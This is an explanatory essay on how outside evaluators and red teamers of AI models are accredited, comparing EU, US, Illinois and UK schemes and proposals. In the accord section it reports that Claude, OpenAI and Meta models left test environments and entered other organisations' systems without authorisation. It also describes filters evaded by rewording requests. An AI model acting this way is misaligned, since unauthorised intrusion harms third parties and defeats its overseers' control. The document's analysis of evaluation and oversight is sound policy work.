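The code is voluntary. Its chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, call it a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under Article 55 of the Act. Article 55 is binding and, unlike the Illinois law, requires adversarial testing, which developers must document. But it sets no qualifications for the testers. A company that hasn't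 signed the code can use people with other backgrounds if it satisfies the Commission that it has met Article 55 some other way.

The EU can also impose much larger fines than Illinois. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act as adopted lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

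### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). It commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and then an outsider check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the results.

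The accord requires "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It sets no qualifications for either, although the two do different jobs. A company could apparently comply by hiring either an accounting firm that reads every procedure but never attacks a model, or a red team that breaks the model repeatedly but never asks who reads the alerts.

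The outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. For example, an auditor could truthfully report that a filter designed to block requests naming a dangerous pathogen works as intended, even if it lets through every request that describes the pathogen in other words. A red teamer who knows some biology would be more likely to notice that the filter's intended scope is too narrow. Wheeler (2026) argues more broadly, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

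The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this promise to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Checking the controls against such intrusions takes someone who understands both networks and AI agents, which seems to be the hardest combination to find.

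The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". But the signatories acknowledged that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, four weeks after the meeting. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same date.

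The order of these deadlines is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Starting early might be useful if the auditor points out that the draft standards are weak, but an auditor who helps write them will later be judging its own advice. As Stan notes, the companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, calls the accord's lack of qualifications for assessors a critical gap. She notes that it also doesn't define what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessments themselves.

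Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors, while a small team of skilled prompt hackers might lose business. That is a reason to be careful about her remedy, particularly about who would write the qualifications. But anyone can verify her criticism by checking the accord, which gives no qualifications.

Following the accord probably wouldn't excuse a company from the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard that the state's emergency management agency has designated. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that such a standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. A promise to hire any kind of auditor is unlikely to meet that condition.

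None of these texts provides for an outside body to approve evaluators in advance, although a UK roadmap and several proposals for new bodies suggest steps toward this.

| Text | Binding? | Competence test for outside evaluators | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting safety experts | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
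| EU code, safety chapter | No, but it is one way to comply with a binding law | Expertise in the risk, plus skill and experience in evaluating models | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office |
| White House accord | No | None | The developer chooses freely |
| California and New York laws | Yes, but only to describe the use of third parties | None | The developer chooses freely |

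## Proposals for accrediting AI evaluators

If the pharmacist, prompt hacker, security specialist and machine learning researcher who red-teamed the hospital's assistant started a company to test models for large developers, a potential client might ask for proof that the company is competent. The pharmacist has a licence, the prompt hacker has a contest record, and the security specialist has an OSCP, but no credential covers what the four can do together. The closest is CREST's accreditation for AI testing, which covers only security.

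AI assurance is a broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems can be trusted, and it includes both red teaming and audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Some proposals for reform would give credentials to individuals, while others would give them to firms or grade the audits. One would match evaluators to jobs without using credentials.

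### Three models in the UK roadmap

The British government's plan is the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT counted over 524 companies in the British assurance market and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market.

ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from a professional body for accountants, gives the case for and against each of the government's options:

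| Model | Who or what gets the credential | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and staff get a career path | Training and exam providers would have to enter the market, and AI changes quickly |
| Process certification | One method, such as performance testing | Methods become more consistent quickly | High costs for small firms, and standards that may be too static |
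| Accreditation by UKAS | A firm | A mark of competence and impartiality, based on global standards | Those standards are still few and narrow |

The prompt hacker would get a certificate by taking a course from an accredited trainer, but he would get onto a register by showing his existing skills and experience to an industry authority, which would compare them with a professional standard. Registration sounds better for someone self-taught, provided the standard counts contest results as experience. The authority can also remove people from the register, and clients can check it before they hire.

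Process certification suits red teaming least. A certifier can check that a firm runs the same performance test the same way each time, but much of a red teamer's value comes from abandoning a procedure that isn't working. The certificate would also belong to the company, so if a pharmacist on its red team resigned, the company might still be certified for a process it could no longer carry out well.

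The government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. According to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, it treated process certification and the accreditation of firms as longer-term goals. It started with a skills framework, which is meant to draw on existing schemes in cybersecurity, data science, software development and auditing. Medicine and biology are not on that list, so the framework may fit the pharmacist's job much less well than her colleagues' jobs.

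### The roadmap after a change of government

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, to do this work. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. The consortium has an initial term of one year.

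These are preparations for a certificate. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, expects the first certificate to be in AI auditing, which it calls the most mature part of the market (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). Red teamers would probably have to wait. In September the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The roadmap had also promised that an £11 million innovation fund would take applications in the spring, but in September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens".

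By then Britain had a new government under Andy Burnham, which had disbanded DSIT by July (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The government's website now labels the roadmap as the previous administration's work. However, Kanishka Narayan, who endorsed the consortium at its launch, was still AI minister in October, when he gave the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The new government doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it will keep the roadmap. The consortium seems to be continuing, and its year ends in mid-2027.

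*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) goes further and proposes a role for UK AISI. The institute would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. The four-person company would apply to UKAS and, if it passed, join a list of potential government suppliers, which private clients could also use.

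Under this proposal, the people setting the requirements would know how to attack a model, which is a large advantage over most accreditation schemes. UK AISI's staff have found universal jailbreaks themselves, and they don't compete for testing contracts. UKAS, by contrast, has been working on accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, and certifying those systems requires little skill at attacking models.

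Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that the institute would need a wider mandate. It also depends on developers' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. The institute might therefore hesitate to set requirements that developers dislike. The risk is smaller for infrastructure, where the government is the customer and can refuse to buy.

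interface, a European think tank, has a similar idea for the EU. The AI Office would run an accreditation scheme for a network of evaluators, checking their competence, independence and integrity, while the Office and member states used grants and competitions to get more firms into the market. The Office would then have examined an evaluator before a developer hired it, instead of reading the developer's explanation afterwards, as it does under the present EU code.

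### An American clearinghouse

The schemes above would let a developer choose any firm on the approved list. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh and published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would instead assign an auditor to each audit. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum benchmarks and collect fees from AI companies that opt in, using some of the money to help new firms enter the market.

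They prefer this to testing by a government agency because, in their view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. Under the clearinghouse, private firms would do the technical work and the government would oversee them.

The four-person company would first submit an application showing that it met the benchmarks. Once accredited, it would wait for assignments instead of pitching to developers. This could suit a small firm of good testers with no sales department.

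How auditors are assigned matters most if some accredited firms are lenient. Suppose two of ten firms are lenient and developers know which two. A developer that can choose its auditor can get a lenient audit every year. With random assignment, its chance of a lenient audit is 20% in any one year and 0.8% (0.2³) for three years in a row.

But the clearinghouse couldn't assign auditors entirely at random, because a firm of network specialists shouldn't assess whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If only two of the ten firms have a biologist, every biological audit will go to one of those two. The developer can probably guess which firm will be assigned, and both firms will get to know the developer well. Neutral assignment therefore requires several qualified firms in each specialty, which makes the funding for new entrants an important part of the proposal.

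The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. Developers can stay out if they expect a bad audit, or leave after getting one. If six developers each paid $5 million a year and two left after harsh reports, the clearinghouse would lose a third of its budget. Its staff would know this when deciding how strict to be. Compulsory membership would remove the problem, but Congress would have to pass a much more demanding law.

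### Private verifiers who certify models

Some American proposals would create a market of private assessors, usually called "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). As the Center for Democracy and Technology describes them, IVOs would certify models against specific claims or requirements. A state could license the IVOs that issue these certificates.

The four-person company would get a licence by applying to the state and showing its staff, methods and finances, but losing one is more complicated. If the state found that the company had been certifying models after an afternoon of prompting, it could withdraw the licence the same day, but twelve models might already be on sale with the company's certificate. Cancelling the certificates would punish developers who had acted in good faith, while leaving them in place would lead hospitals to believe that the state still vouched for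 work it had just condemned. A sensible law would probably give the developers a fixed period to find another verifier and make the withdrawal public in the meantime.

The wording of audit requirements also matters a great deal. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. Licensing better auditors would not have helped if the law didn't require audits where they were needed.

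### Levels for the audit

An accredited firm can still do a shallow audit, sometimes because its client won't let it do a deeper one. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the audit separately from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What the audit involves | Can auditors do it now? |
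|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly covers a particular system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less trust in the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted than AAL-2 | No |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

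Audits at different levels require people with different skills. The four-person company could probably contribute a lot to an AAL-1 audit, because it can attack the model the developer provides and judge the answers. At AAL-2, it would also have to read internal records, interview staff and notice when their accounts didn't match. At AAL-4, auditors would have to establish that the model under test was the one customers were using and that the developer hadn't hidden another. The four-person company doesn't know how to do that, and apparently nobody else does yet.

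Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without all the necessary expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. The four-person company might receive low-tier accreditation with an endorsement in medical testing, then join a larger auditor on jobs that require a larger firm.

Access gets harder to arrange as audits go deeper. To protect trade secrets, a company might show some material only to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises, or let an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Both methods can keep information from the auditor who would understand it. If only the team's machine learning researcher reads the safety records, he may not notice that the company never tested doses for children. A summary could leave out the same fact, and the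 team's pharmacist would have no reason to ask about it.

An audit's level does not indicate how safe the model is, since an AAL-2 audit can find a model dangerous and an AAL-1 audit can correctly find one safe. Buyers could easily mistake the level for a safety grade, particularly if developers advertise "AAL-2" without the audit's conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues have the most developed proposal for how an auditor could lose its accreditation. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The proposal also answers Desai's question about the White House accord, which was who audits the AI auditors.

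The findings could lapse too. Each would list its assumptions and stop being valid when one of them failed. If the hospital's red team had concluded that patient records were safe because the assistant couldn't send mail outside the hospital, that conclusion would lapse once someone enabled outside mail.

### Choosing evaluators without a licence

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues begin with who should design a given test rather than with credentials. The options they consider are a government institute, an institute working with contractors, an outside group with a grant, and the AI company itself.

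Four of their criteria concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgent it is
- whether the people designing the test have good reason to prevent the harm

The other four criteria concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can check that it works. These criteria determine which evaluators could do the job. The choice among those evaluators depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough. A conflict of interest matters less if a public body could tell that a test was bad.

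They apply this to three cases. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons might need classified information and deep access to the model, so a government institute should design it in-house. A study of whether unclassified information from a model helps novices needs biologists but not classified information or special access, so governments should fund several outside groups to design it, and perhaps also require AI companies to design such studies. They recommend the same approach for cyberattack tests that don't need access to the model's internals.

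They assume that the novice study would be fairly cheap to design because it involves no long technical process, but the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests otherwise. Far fewer participants succeeded than its designers had expected, so even that trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. A good design might have required a pilot study first.

Criteria like these avoid most of the bureaucracy of licensing. The pharmacist could design a dosing test because she knows about doses and the hospital can check her work, whatever certificates she holds. The drawback is that someone competent has to judge whether the criteria are met for every job. A government institute may be able to do this, but the hospital's purchasing department probably can't. The best argument for accreditation is that one expert body can judge evaluators for many buyers.

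Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies use accreditation to endorse good evaluators without barring those who lack it. They also suggest that government institutes negotiate with AI companies on evaluators' behalf, for instance over model access, so that evaluators depend less on keeping those companies happy.

### Keeping credentials current

Opponents of accreditation often point out that AI changes too quickly for exams to keep up. The British government made the same point about its own options, and *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from its Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), warned that certification has to withstand substantial and continual change.

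The objection that certificates go out of date is strong for exams about particular attacks. If certificates last three years and people qualify at a steady rate, the average certificate in use is 18 months old. In December 2026, the average certificate would therefore date from mid-2025, before OpenAI had published anything about GPT-Red. The objection is much weaker for rules about conflicts of interest or patient confidentiality, which change slowly. An accreditor could test people on those rules every few years and test their attack skills several times a year with newly planted flaws.

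A harder problem is that nobody may know what to put in the exam. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. An accreditor could therefore keep its syllabus current and still certify people in methods that don't work.

### Small firms and outsiders

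Accreditation requires roughly the same amount of paperwork whatever a firm's size. If accreditation cost £40,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a firm earning £400,000 and 0.01% for one earning £400 million. British officials saw this problem in the certification of cybersecurity products, where cost and delay deterred many firms.

Shutting out small firms could leave some flaws unfound. In bug bounties, newcomers tend to find flaws that established searchers have missed, which suggests that large firms might not find the same flaws as small ones. Some of the best prompt hackers don't belong to any firm.

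If accreditation were voluntary, a four-person company could work without it, but perhaps not for long. techUK reports that procurement teams increasingly treat AI governance as a contractual requirement, and that insurers consider assurance when they decide on coverage. If both started asking for accredited evaluators, the company would in practice need accreditation to get work.

Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. But the protection would depend on following established best practices, which amateurs may not know. It would probably be better to require accreditation only for formal audits and also keep a bounty programme open to everyone. Accredited auditors could then check whether the developer had fixed the problems amateurs reported.

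### Who writes the rules

The UK consortium's core members include BCS, which brings experience of certification; the British Standards Institution, which publishes standards; and UKAS, which would accredit firms. All three could gain work from the system they are helping to design. The other members include the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two individual experts, but no red-teaming company.

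The American proposals raise the same concern. The paper on assurance levels has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and from AIUC, which sells insurance and certificates for AI agents. All three organizations would benefit from more auditing.

Excluding everyone with an interest would exclude most people who know how to test a model, and having an interest isn't evidence of bad faith. A better protection is to have different people draft and approve the standards. Brundage and colleagues would give the government the final say. That helps only if someone in government can tell when a requirement is too easy or describes exactly what one company already sells. UK AISI has such people, but many governments don't.

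### Job offers and future access

An evaluator can pass an exam and still be biased. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, which works with AI companies and civil society, points out that even a rigorous evaluation isn't enough if people don't trust the evaluator.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the conditions leave large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the forum's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator is partway through assessing his sister's AI company when she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that a critical report will mean no invitation to evaluate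 the next model.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse, developers would no longer invite their own evaluators, though this alone wouldn't stop them from offering evaluators jobs. To address that, Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before anyone moves between industry and auditing, in either direction, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties.

Waiting periods can keep needed expertise out of audits. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the expertise needed to design evaluations is in the private sector. Someone who left a developer's red team last month probably knows its newest safeguards better than any outsider, and a two-year ban would keep her from auditing until much of that knowledge was out of date. Banning her only from auditing her former employer, and requiring disclosure for other clients, would lose less expertise. But former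 colleagues and unsold shares would still give her reasons to favor the industry, so the strictest audits may need the full ban anyway.

### When accreditation makes buyers careless

The hospital might do less testing of its own once it sees that an accredited firm has tested the system. For example, before accreditation, the supplier's tester might catch 40% of serious flaws and the hospital's own check half of the rest, for a total of 70%. If accreditation raises the tester's rate to 60% but leads the hospital to drop its own check, total detection falls from 70% to 60%.

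Making auditors liable for false assurance would give them a reason to be careful, but it would also affect what they were willing to say. *Independent evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, cites a commenter who thought that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for mistakes. An auditor can safely say whether outside biologists tested the model. A buyer would rather know whether a skilled attacker could get past the safeguards in a month, but no sensible auditor would certify that this couldn't happen.

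As a compromise, auditors could certify who attacked the model, for how long, with what access, and what they found. The auditors could be liable for lying about any of this without having to guarantee that the next attacker will fail. This record would be more useful to a buyer than a certification logo, but only if the buyer reads it.

### The roadmap and the clearinghouse compared

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The UK roadmap and the American clearinghouse have different weaknesses.

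| Possible failure | UK roadmap | American clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking how serious risks arise | Likely at first, if the first certificate is for auditors rather than people who attack models | Depends on the benchmarks for accreditation |
| Neglecting common harms | Less likely, because it covers ordinary uses of AI in business and public services | More likely, because it concentrates on audits of model developers |
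| Protecting companies more than the public | More likely, because the code is voluntary and clients choose their assessors | Less likely for companies that join, but companies can stay out |

The roadmap is probably more useful to the hospital, since an audit of the underlying model could easily miss a wrong dose in a referral summary. A register of qualified assessors, if it admitted pharmacists, would help the hospital find someone to check for such errors.

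The clearinghouse is better suited to a developer whose model might help someone make a weapon. In that case, the public can't choose the evaluator and the developer has the most to lose from a frank report, so who assigns the evaluator matters more than whether the evaluator has an extra certificate. The clearinghouse would still need enough biologists to assign.
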